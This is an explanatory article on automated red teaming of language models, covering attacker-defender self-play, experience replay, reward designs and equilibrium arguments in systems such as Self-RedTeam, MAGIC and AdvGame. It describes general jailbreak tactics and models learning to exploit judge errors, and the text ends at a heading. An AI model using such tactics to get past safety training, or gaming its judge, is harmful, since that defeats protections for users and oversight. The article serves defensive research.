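# Self-play and experience replay in automated attacks on AI safety defences

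## What are automated jailbreak attacks, self-play and experience replay?

In an automated jailbreak attack, one language model, the attacker, writes prompts to make another, the defender, break its safety rules. A judge, usually a third model, scores whether each attack succeeded. Developers run such attacks on their own systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do, then train the defender on what they find. In self-play, the attacker and defender both learn by playing against each other, either as two models or as one model in two roles. Experience replay means training again on past attempts, stored in a replay pool, alongside new ones. Both techniques predate today's chatbots and were developed in research on programs that learn by trial and error in games and simulations.

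### Safety training, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Before release, developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests or to answer them only in a safe way. *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes the two usual methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on requests paired with desirable responses, which makes similar responses more likely. Reinforcement learning needs only the malicious requests. The model writes its own responses, and training makes the safe ones more likely. Neither method guarantees a safe response, so a new wording of a familiar request may still produce a harmful one.

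A jailbreak is a prompt that exploits this gap to get help the model was trained to refuse. Common jailbreaks reword the request, set it inside fictional role-play or approach it indirectly. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source it should not obey. In a direct injection, a user types something that overrides the instructions of the company running the service. In an indirect injection, the text sits in a web page, a retrieved document or the output of a software tool, and an AI agent reads it while doing a task for someone else.

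In a jailbreak, the user is after forbidden content, so the topic of the request gives some warning. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the instruction may look ordinary. Sending a file to a web address, for example, is a normal task if the user asked for it but theft if the instruction came from a stranger's web page. The defender therefore has to track where each instruction came from. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system and developer instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything that arrives through a tool.

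### One attempt from goal to reward

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, the paper that introduced the Safety Self-Play system, write out a single attempt in full. Training draws a harmful goal from a list of 5,000, for instance a request for instructions on stealing someone's identity. The attacker receives the goal and writes an attack prompt. The defender receives the attack prompt and writes a response. The judge, a separate language model with explicit guidelines on prohibited uses, then considers how far the response serves the harmful intent and how severe the violation is, and gives one score from 1 to 5. A refusal or a safe redirection earns a 1, and a response that directly fulfils the harmful goal earns a 5. Two formulas turn the score into rewards:

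attacker's reward = (score − 1) / 4

defender's reward = (5 − score) / 4

A score of 2 gives the attacker a reward of 0.25 and the defender 0.75. The rewards always add up to 1, so the contest is a zero-sum game, in which one side gains what the other loses.

The usual summary of many attempts is the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attacked goals, that the judge counts as successful. The choice of denominator changes the figure a great deal. If each of an attacker's prompts works 4% of the time, the success rate per attack is 4%, but with a hundred independent tries at every goal, the attacker would succeed at least once on about 98% of the goals. In one experiment on the number of tries, Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one attack succeeds, so the rates from that experiment are not comparable with rates per prompt.

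### Learning from reward

The rewards train the model through reinforcement learning. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the basic scheme, in which a learner observes an input, produces an output and receives a single number indicating how good the output was. The policy is the learner's current way of choosing outputs. For a language model, that is the probability it gives to each possible next piece of text. An update is a small change to the model's internal weights that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Supervised learning, by contrast, needs the correct output for every input. Nobody has a list of correct attacks, especially against a defender that keeps changing, but a judge can still score the attacks a model writes.

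On-policy learning uses only the current model's own outputs, while off-policy learning can also use outputs from earlier versions. On-policy data are always up to date, but they can trap the learner in a loop. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a game-playing network that favours moving left, so its new data come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen. If an update makes it favour moving right, the data switch sides too. Learning can then oscillate or get stuck on a poor strategy. An attacker can get caught in the same loop. Once role-play prompts earn the most reward, they will make up most of the next batch, leaving little else to learn from in the following update. If this continues, the attacker narrows to a few kinds of attack that already work, which is called attack collapse.

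### Self-play in board games

Tesauro's TD-Gammon, an early success of self-play, was a neural network that chose the moves for both sides in backgammon and learned from the results. It began with random weights, so its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. After 200,000 games, a version with no built-in knowledge of good play matched Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on records of expert games. Later versions, with some hand-designed features, played nearly as well as the best humans.

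Mnih and colleagues recount that early attempts to repeat the backgammon result in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Many researchers came to think backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice push the program into positions it would not otherwise visit. That doubt faded with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero used one learning method to beat the strongest existing programs in Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second against 70 million for its opponent Stockfish, so its advantage did not come from faster search. Its skill was still narrow, since a network trained on shogi could not play Go well.

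In chess, the rules determine who has won. In jailbreaking, a judge model decides whether an attack succeeded, and it can be wrong, so an attacker that learns from it may learn to exploit its errors. The two sides' tasks are also unequal, because an outside adversary needs only one attack to succeed while the defender has to withstand all of them.

### Experience replay from Lin to Atari

*Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) introduced experience replay for a simulated creature that had to find food and avoid moving enemies. Each experience was a record of the situation, the action, the new situation and the reward. Earlier algorithms used each record once and threw it away. Lin thought this wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that involve damage, are harmful to obtain. Experience replay stores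 the records and presents them to the learning algorithm repeatedly.

Lin gave two warnings about replay. The first is that replaying an experience too often can mislead the learner. If an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time, and the learner keeps replaying one occasion when it escaped the penalty, it will come to rate the action as harmless. The second is that replay helps only while the laws of the environment stay the same or change slowly, because otherwise old experiences become "irrelevant or even harmful". This applies directly to self-play, where the defender is the attacker's environment and changes with every update, so a stored attack may carry a reward that it would no longer earn.

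The method became widely known through the Atari networks of 2013 to 2015, which learned video games from pixels. Mnih and colleagues stored the last million frames of play and drew random samples from them for each update. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so training on them in order repeats almost the same lesson, and random sampling breaks up that correlation. Sampling also averages the data over many past versions of the policy, which dampens the left-right loop. Learning must then be off-policy, because the stored frames were produced with older weights. The 2013 network outperformed all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post on the 2015 version, reports that performance deteriorated severely without replay.

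Random draws treat every memory alike. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, instead replayed surprising experiences more often, measuring surprise by the gap between the network's prediction and what followed. An experience *i* with priority *p* had the probability

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

of being the next one replayed. With α at 0 every memory has an equal chance, and a higher α favours the surprising ones more strongly. This beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. But when the program always picked the most surprising memory, it went over the same small subset repeatedly and became prone to overfitting, meaning that it fitted those cases at the expense of others. Schaul and colleagues kept an element of chance in the selection for that reason. So even in Atari, replay could preserve rare events or narrow the diet, depending on how the program chose from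 the pool.

### Automated red teaming

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults. People first red-teamed language models by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's study. Manual red teaming is slow and expensive. Meta used more than 350 people over several months to red-team its Llama 2-Chat model.

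Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model to write the attacks. This attacker generated questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (adjustable weights) replied, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. Without extra training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 3.7% (18,444) drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions from that attacker contained the word "invisible". It mostly repeated one kind of question that worked, about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. This is an early and clear example of attack collapse. It happened despite a penalty for drifting from the attacker's starting behaviour, and a stronger penalty gave more varied questions but fewer offensive replies. The chatbot stayed fixed during these experiments,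 and Perez and colleagues suggested training both models jointly as a next step.

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trained both an attacker and a defender, in alternating rounds. Both started from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the process began with about 2,400 handwritten prompts, 1,700 of them for training. In each round, the attacker took prompts that had worked in the previous round and wrote similar ones. The defender answered, and two reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. When a new prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker trained with the old prompt as input and the new one as output. The defender trained on its own answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness. The helpfulness requirement guarded against over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. MART used fine-tuning on filtered examples, without reinforcement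 learning, and reused successful attacks only from the previous round.

The share of unsafe answers, as the safety reward model counted them, fell on both sets of test prompts:

| Stage | Own test prompts | Anthropic's test prompts | Attacker's new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before MART | 31.38% | 26.73% | – |
| Round 1 | 15.43% | 15.05% | 29.74% |
| Round 2 | 10.11% | 9.99% | 31.89% |
| Round 3 | 5.85% | 7.31% | 20.33% |
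| Round 4 | 4.79% | 6.92% | 10.21% |

The attacker kept pace for two rounds and then fell behind. By the fourth round it had too few successes to provide material for a fifth, so Ge and colleagues stopped. The headline improvement, an 84.7% drop on their own test prompts, was scored by a reward model that had also helped choose the training data. Human raters found a smaller but still large drop of 53.7%, from 17.2% to 8.0%.

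### From fixed attack sets to joint training

By 2026 several groups held that no fixed set of attacks was enough. Wallace and colleagues argue that such datasets are small enough for a model to overfit, so it learns to stop the attack patterns in the data but remains vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that frozen attackers become obsolete as the defence improves. In a small example from the MART experiments, nonsense suffixes that a search procedure had optimised to force compliance were the strongest attack in round 1 but lost their effect after one round of defence training.

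In the same experiments, however, Llama 2-Chat, which had been through months of human red teaming, gave answers that human raters judged unsafe to only 4.2% of the test prompts, about half of MART's rate. The test prompts followed Llama 2's own collection process, which may have helped it. Still, enough human-written attacks evidently give considerable protection against familiar kinds of prompts. The comparison doesn't test an attacker that adapts to the finished model, which is the threat that concerns critics of fixed datasets.

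Alternating rounds only partly solve the problem, because each side still trains against a fixed opponent. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that attackers in such cycles overfit to obsolete weaknesses while defenders patch them late. Their system, Self-RedTeam, first released in 2025, updates both roles together. They name AdvGame and WaltzRL as concurrent projects from the same year. Safety Self-Play followed in January 2026 with a replay pool of past failures, and in July OpenAI presented GPT-Red, an attacker trained against many defenders at once.

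How much these systems gain from borrowing self-play and experience replay depends on three questions. The first is whether replay keeps an attacker's attacks varied or makes it repeat the few that already work. The second is whether self-play produces attacks that would also beat a defender the attacker has never encountered, or only tunes them to one opponent's quirks. The third is whether defenders build up resistance or learn to stop only the latest attacks and lose their resistance to older ones, a failure known as forgetting. A falling attack success rate during training cannot answer the third question, because the attacker and defender are both changing. It can be answered with a cross-play table, which tests attackers saved at different times against defenders saved at different times. A defender that forgets will hold against the newest attacker in the table but lose to an older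 one.

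## How does an attacker learn by playing against a defender?

Self-RedTeam uses a single language model as both attacker and defender. The model writes an attack, answers it, and then learns from a judge's verdict on the exchange.

### One round of Self-RedTeam

A round starts with a seed request from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts for safety training. Liu and colleagues drew 26,000 seeds, half of them harmful and half harmless. The harmless seeds often resemble the harmful ones. One harmful seed is a request for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart is a request for a program that reads public ones.

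The model receives the seed request with instructions to act as the attacker. It reasons in writing about how to change the request, then produces a rewritten prompt. It should make a harmful request stealthier without changing its aim, or make a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it innocent. The same model then acts as the defender and sees only the rewritten prompt. It also reasons before it answers, and neither role can see the other's reasoning.

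The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with seven billion parameters. It gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless answer and loses it for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the reverse. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's total. If both amounts are 1, the possible outcomes are:

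| Rewritten prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless, and not a refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Two smaller rewards are outside this zero-sum game. The attacker and defender each earn one for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer. The attacker earns the other if its rewrite keeps a harmful seed harmful or a harmless seed harmless.

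Finally, the learning algorithm, REINFORCE++, updates the model. It compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same role and makes better-than-average outputs more likely. Liu and colleagues found it critical to keep separate averages for attack and defence, because one set of weights is learning from opposite rewards. A small penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. The updated model then generates the next batch of attacks and defends against them. A full run of 200 steps took about two to four hours on four H200 graphics processors.

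### Why harmless prompts must be in the game

If every prompt were harmful, the defender could win by refusing everything. It would never learn to tell dangerous requests from safe ones, and the attacker would have no successes to learn from. Harmless prompts reduce the reward for refusing everything. In the table above, a defender that refuses a harmless prompt earns 0 when it could have earned 2.

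Some harmless prompts also have to look like attacks. If only harmful requests were elaborately disguised, the defender could learn to refuse anything elaborate, so the Self-RedTeam attacker rewrites harmless seeds too. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trained one defender on plain harmful requests alone, with no attacker, and that defender then answered only 49.6% of harmless prompts that imitated attacks, down from 99.2%. The defender also needs practice with plain wording, so Self-RedTeam sends it half the seeds of each kind unchanged.

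Rewriting creates a loophole because the attacker can change what a request is about. Self-RedTeam's judge labels the rewritten prompt, and the attacker loses reward if the label no longer matches the seed's. MAGIC bases its refusal reward on the original seed and has no reward for preserving intent. If its attacker removes everything harmful from a harmful seed, a harmless answer still counts as a failure to refuse. With both amounts at 1, the attacker's reward then rises from −2 to 0 without any jailbreak.

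### How GRPO turns scores into learning

MAGIC and several related systems use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. The attacker writes a group of attacks on one goal, the defender answers each of them, and the judge scores the answers. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each attack:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

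A positive advantage makes the text of that attack more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change these probabilities and, like REINFORCE++, penalises drift from a reference model.

Suppose the attacker makes four attempts and only the first succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is about 0.433. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives about 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Before rounding, the four advantages add up to zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that they always do, so a group can only teach the model to prefer some of its attempts over others.

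If all four attacks fail, every reward equals the mean and the advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets the advantage to zero in such cases, so the group contributes nothing. A defender that blocks everything can therefore leave the attacker with no signal about which attacks came closest to succeeding. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the defender also gets no reward signal from a group in which every response is unsafe, which leaves only the penalty for drift.

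Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give the probability of an uninformative group. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the group has *G* attempts, it is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

With four attempts per group and a 50% success rate, 12.5% of groups are uninformative. At a 4% success rate the figure is about 85%, and at 1% it is about 96%. Doubling the group to eight attempts at a 4% success rate still leaves about 72% of groups uninformative. So the attacker's learning slows sharply just as the defender becomes good, which is when new kinds of attack would be most useful.

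Nie and colleagues found that in training on school mathematics, 69% of groups of four answers were uninformative, mostly because every answer was wrong. Increasing the group size from four to eight raised final accuracy from 28.4% to 81.7%. Giving each correct answer +1 and each wrong answer −1, regardless of the rest of the group, raised accuracy with groups of four to 73.8%. The same arithmetic applies to attackers, though the gains may differ when the defender is also learning.

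Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tried other ways to preserve the training signal. They trained the attacker alone before letting the defender learn, so that the defender would not dominate from the start. Their judge scored both the attack prompt and the defender's response, using scores between 0 and 1 to make ties less common. If the attacks are all failing, however, graded scores can let a trivial difference affect the update as strongly as a real success. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 produce almost the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards.

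Self-RedTeam is less exposed to the problem because it makes one attempt per seed and compares it with attempts on other seeds. A goal that always fails still yields a negative signal, as long as attacks on other goals succeed.

### What changes when the defender keeps learning

In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), one of Self-RedTeam's creators, explains why a defender that is also learning should produce more varied attacks. The defender soon patches the attacker's best exploit, so that exploit stops earning reward and the attacker has to find others.

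To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a second attacker against a fixed defender. They measured diversity by turning each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse by this measure. The attacker trained against the fixed defender drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when its seeds were about other subjects. Its success rate stayed high, but its rewrites preserved the intent of the seed much less often than those of the self-play attacker.

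Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics:

| Measure | Self-play | Fixed defender |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks using the commonest tactic | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Effective number of tactics | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The effective number of tactics is 2 raised to the power of the distribution's entropy, which measures how evenly the attacks are spread across tactics. Four tactics used equally often would give an effective number of 4. The attacker that faced a fixed defender almost always placed the request in a detailed background story. The self-play attacker also softened the wording, implied the harm, and gave harmful requests a moral justification.

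This is good evidence that a defender that keeps changing reduces attack collapse, but weaker evidence that self-play creates variety. Self-play raised diversity by only 4.1% compared with the model before any training, so the 17.8% gap probably exists largely because the other attacker lost diversity. Jaques hopes that the loop will "eventually cover the entire space of attacks", but an effective count of 4.6 out of 35 known tactics is far from that.

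Liu and colleagues also report that the attacks were new in a stronger sense, because the untrained model assigned them low probability. Its perplexity, which is higher for less likely text, was 24.74 on the self-play attacks and 8.62 on the comparison attacks. The main text attributes the 8.62 to the attacker trained against the fixed defender, but the appendix attributes it to the untrained attacker. Only the appendix's version is supported by a table, so the figures do not show that self-play found more unusual attacks than ordinary attacker training. Garbled or overwrought prompts would also raise perplexity.

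### How much safer the defender became

Liu and colleagues trained five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and a version of that Llama model with its safety training removed. The most informative comparison is with a defender trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. Some runs also included supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 ordinary examples to preserve conversational ability. The table below shows attack success rates against the largest Qwen model on four sets of disguised harmful prompts. The last column shows the model's win rate against a GPT-4-class model on everyday instructions.

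| Training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DAN | Instruction win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 74.2% | 16.9% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4% | 9.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 5.4% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Fixed prompts and fine-tuning | 50.5% | 12.2% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and fine-tuning | 37.2% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

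Self-play alone gave the safest model, but it became much worse at following ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning restored that ability but lost part of the safety gain. Self-play still clearly outperformed training on fixed prompts on WildJailbreak, though the training seeds came from the same collection. On HarmBench and DAN, the fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the standard Llama model did slightly better after training on fixed prompts than after self-play.

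The paper reports a reduction in attack success of up to 95%. This matches Llama's result on plainly worded harmful requests, where the success rate was already low and fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On disguised prompts, attack success fell by 33% to 68% for the four models with ordinary safety training. Attacks that adapt to the finished model remained more dangerous. The success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly refines a prompt after seeing the target's replies, fell from 21.8% to 10.8% against the largest Qwen model. The rate for X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%.

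Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed prompts, mainly because the model had to write new attacks as it went.

### The guarantee at a Nash equilibrium

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about an idealised game. In this game, an unsafe response earns the defender −1, a safe one earns 0 or more, and the attacker tries to minimise the defender's average reward. The theorem states that the defender responds safely to every possible prompt at a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own.

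The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could then send that prompt every time and hold the defender's reward to −1. Since the attacker is already playing its best strategy, the defender must be getting −1 or less. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything. It would gain by switching, so the pair was not at equilibrium.

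Wen and colleagues object that this proves safety only on average. Language models choose their responses partly at random, so a defender might answer a certain prompt unsafely 10% of the time, for a reward of −1, and give a good safe answer worth 0.5 the rest of the time. Its average reward would be 0.35, so it would count as safe under this argument despite the unsafe answers.

MAGIC therefore uses a stricter idea, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. The attacker moves first, and the defender must have the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. If the defender ever gave a reply that scored below the best one available, it could raise its average by giving the best one instead. The best reply scores at least as well as a refusal, so every reply the defender might give is safe. This closes the gap in the first theorem, but mostly by assuming that the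 defender always picks the highest-scoring reply to any prompt, but training only improves its replies to prompts it meets.

Both guarantees depend on conditions that real training meets only in part:

- **The judge must be right.** The theorems define safety by the judge's score, so a harmful answer that the judge misses counts as safe. Liu and colleagues found that the gains survived a change of training judge and also appeared under independent judges. That makes it unlikely that the model merely learned to please WildGuard, but it does not show that the judge catches everything.
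- **The attacker must be able to send any prompt.** The first proof needs an attacker that can find the one bad prompt and repeat it. Real attackers must stay close to the seed and to the style of the original model. Liu and colleagues accordingly limit the guarantee to attackers that satisfy the game's constraints.
- **The players must reach the equilibrium.** Neither theorem shows that training gets there. *DACE* (2026), which builds on MAGIC's game, calls the equilibrium idealised and argues that in practice training ends in attack collapse and forgetting instead.

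The condition that the defender can always refuse and that a refusal scores 0 or more is easier to meet, at least for harmful prompts. But a defender that refuses everything also satisfies the first theorem's conclusion, so the theorem guarantees safety but not usefulness.

A model trained to balance reward against a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour will keep some probability on anything the original might have said, including unsafe answers. With a finite penalty, training can make those answers rare but cannot rule them out.

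In practice, training stops short of the ideal. After self-play and fine-tuning, the largest Qwen model still gave harmful answers to 37.2% of the WildJailbreak attacks. At an equilibrium with a perfect judge and an unrestricted attacker, the figure would be zero. Jaques says the defender is fully safe "if the game converges". The theorem is a reason to train the two sides together, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular trained model is safe.

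### Should one side's loss be the other's gain?

Wang and colleagues argue that the zero-sum rewards in Safety Self-Play stabilise training because the attacker and defender cannot both raise their scores through a degenerate solution. MAGIC keeps the zero-sum core but changes the players and when they learn.

Wen and colleagues use separate models for the attacker and defender because they expected opposite goals to conflict inside one set of weights. The attacker is first trained on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by another model. Without this preparation, a safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks. Training then alternates between the two models. While the attacker stays frozen, the defender writes a group of responses to each attack and learns from them through GRPO. The defender then stays frozen while the attacker writes a group of attacks for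 each seed. This follows the order of the real game, in which the defender replies to a known prompt and the attacker has to anticipate the reply.

On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, MAGIC cut the success rate of disguised attacks in WildGuardTest from 36.5% to 2.3%. Qwen3Guard, the judge in that test, had also supplied the training rewards. The improvement was smaller with GPT-4o as the judge and attacks that adapt to the defender. PAIR's success rate fell from 44.4% to 25.3%, and the rate for AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own library of strategies, fell from 75% to 54.7%.

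MAGIC's own comparisons also give mixed support for training the attacker. A defender trained against a prepared but frozen attacker let through 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks, while the full system, whose attacker kept learning, let through 19.8%. The full system was better at answering harmless requests and following instructions, so the learning attacker seems to have improved the balance between safety and usefulness more than safety itself. The attacker also became less successful against the defender late in training, which may have limited how much the defender learned from it.

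Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) reject the zero-sum design in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which describes Meta's AdvGame system. They point out that an attacker rewarded simply for the defender doing badly can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish. Gibberish is neither a proper refusal nor a useful answer, so the defender loses even though the attacker has obtained nothing harmful. Self-RedTeam's rewards contain a milder version of this flaw. Gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt would probably count as a harmless answer that is not a refusal, which raises the attacker's reward from −2 to 0.

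AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. On a harmful seed, the attacker is rewarded when the defender complies. On a harmless seed, it is rewarded when the defender deflects, meaning that the answer steers away from the request towards safe, related information. The defender is rewarded for the opposite in each case. A gibberish answer neither complies nor deflects well, so it no longer helps the attacker.

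The judge also works differently. Paulus and colleagues argue that language models give inconsistent absolute scores but are better at choosing between two answers. For each seed, training therefore proceeds by comparison:

1. The attacker writes two prompts, and a judge discards any that have strayed from the seed.
2. The defender writes two responses to each remaining prompt, and the judge picks the better one.
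3. The judge compares the winning responses to the two prompts and decides which prompt was the better attack. If only one prompt was faithful to the seed, that one wins automatically.
4. Both models learn to prefer the winners to the losers.

The check in step 1 is necessary because the judge compares responses with the seed and does not see the attack prompt. If the attacker changed a harmless question about cooking into one about gardening, the judge would mistake a good answer for a deflection.

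For the final step, the main version of AdvGame uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a winning text *w* and a losing text *l*, the training loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the current model gives to a text, π₀ is the probability under the original model, β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely than under the original model.

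DPO can learn off-policy, so AdvGame generates its training texts with a running average of recent model versions, which smooths out sudden changes. When the current model generated them instead, the defender ended up less safe. Judging responses one at a time also produced worse models despite better scores during training. Paulus and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models were exploiting the judge. A version of AdvGame with GRPO was unstable, though they suggest that better tuning or rewards might fix it. Bullwinkel and colleagues later trained both sides with GRPO, using the attacker's head start and several separate reward scores.

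All three groups tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on disguised attacks from WildJailbreak:

| | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One, in both roles | Two | Two |
| Updates | Both roles together | Alternating | Both models together |
| Core reward | Zero-sum scores | Zero-sum scores | Pairwise preferences, not zero-sum |
| Judge in the test | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
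| Success rate before training | 86.4% | 70.1% | 69.6% |
| After Self-RedTeam | 48.9% | 44.2% | 41.1% |
| After the group's own system | 48.9% | 19.8% | 8.5% |

The starting rates differ by up to 17 percentage points for the same model, so only figures within one column are comparable. MAGIC and AdvGame each beat Self-RedTeam by a wide margin in their own tests. Paulus and colleagues also report a large lead for AdvGame against PAIR, an attack that succeeded on 7.2% of goals against AdvGame's defender and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam's. AdvGame had no lead against GCG, a method that searches for unreadable strings of text, which succeeded on 25.3% and 23.4% respectively. AdvGame's attacker learns to write only readable prompts, and Paulus and colleagues recommend separate filters for unreadable ones.

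These margins do not show that a non-zero-sum reward is better in itself, because AdvGame also used separate models, a different kind of judge, a different learning method and far more computing power (up to 48 hours on 16 H200 processors). MAGIC improved greatly on Self-RedTeam while keeping a zero-sum core. The two newer systems share one structural change, giving the attacker and defender separate models.

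## Should one model play both attacker and defender?

Self-RedTeam and Safety Self-Play train a single set of weights in both roles, while MAGIC, AdvGame and GPT-Red keep the attacker and defender separate. In direct comparisons of the two designs, Wang and colleagues found that splitting the roles weakened the defender, but *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that it strengthened both sides, most clearly in a small model. The two studies separated the roles in different ways, so both findings may be right.

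### The case for sharing

Red teaming is most useful when the attacks expose a particular defender's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues argue that separate models do this less well, and that a model which attacks itself can "directly discover and immunize against its own weaknesses". Using one model for both roles also keeps the attacker up to date, because every update to the defender changes the attacker too. Practice at disguising harmful requests might also help the model recognise disguises.

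Using one model for both roles also saves memory. Fully training two models means storing two sets of weights, along with the gradients and running statistics that the learning algorithm keeps for each weight. Sharing saves less computing time, since either design has to generate every attack and response and learn from both.

To test Safety Self-Play's shared design, Wang and colleagues replaced the single model with two independent ones that still trained against each other. They then attacked the defenders with six known methods, including GCG, the search for unreadable strings. The table shows attack success rates:

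| Starting model | GCG, one model | GCG, two models | Average of six attacks, one model | Average of six attacks, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 8.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 5.5% | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| Mistral 3 8B | 8.5% | 11.0% | 5.3% | 8.0% |

The shared model did better than the split version in all 24 pairings of model and attack, and splitting it hurt performance more than removing the replay pool. Both versions were still strong defenders compared with the undefended Qwen model, against which GCG succeeded 85.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues describe the split version only as two independent models. They don't say whether it had the same computing budget or was tuned as carefully.

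### How sharing could weaken the attacker

La Malfa and colleagues argue that a shared model can settle into self-consistency, where it writes attacks that it already knows how to resist. Their argument starts from the update that Self-RedTeam makes after each game, which is proportional to

r × [∇ log π(response | attack) − ∇ log π(attack)]

Here r is the defender's reward, π is the probability the model assigns to a text, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that makes that text more likely. If the defender resists, r is positive, so the update makes the response more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack succeeds, r is negative and both effects reverse.

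Separate models learn in the same way, but each change then affects only one role. In a shared model, learning to see through a disguise may also alter how the model writes disguises. If *g*ᴀ is the direction that most improves the attacks and *g*ᴅ the direction that most improves the defence, a small defence update of size η changes the model's skill at attacking by roughly

η × (*g*ᴀ · *g*ᴅ)

When this product is negative, improving the defence makes the attacker worse. Training could stall at a point where the two roles' updates cancel out, although either role could still improve on its own. Separate models cannot stall in this way, because each role's updates change only its own weights.

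This shows only that self-consistency is possible. Self-RedTeam's training curves can't show whether it happens. Liu and colleagues saw the attacker's success decline as the defender improved, but a weakening attacker would produce the same curve. Outside attacks are a better test, and Self-RedTeam's defenders usually withstood them better than defenders trained on fixed prompts. Sharing a model therefore didn't prevent useful learning, though it may have limited it.

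Separate weights also let researchers freeze one side while the other learns, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, or train one attacker against many defenders, as Wallace and colleagues do.

### Why always refusing can be an equilibrium

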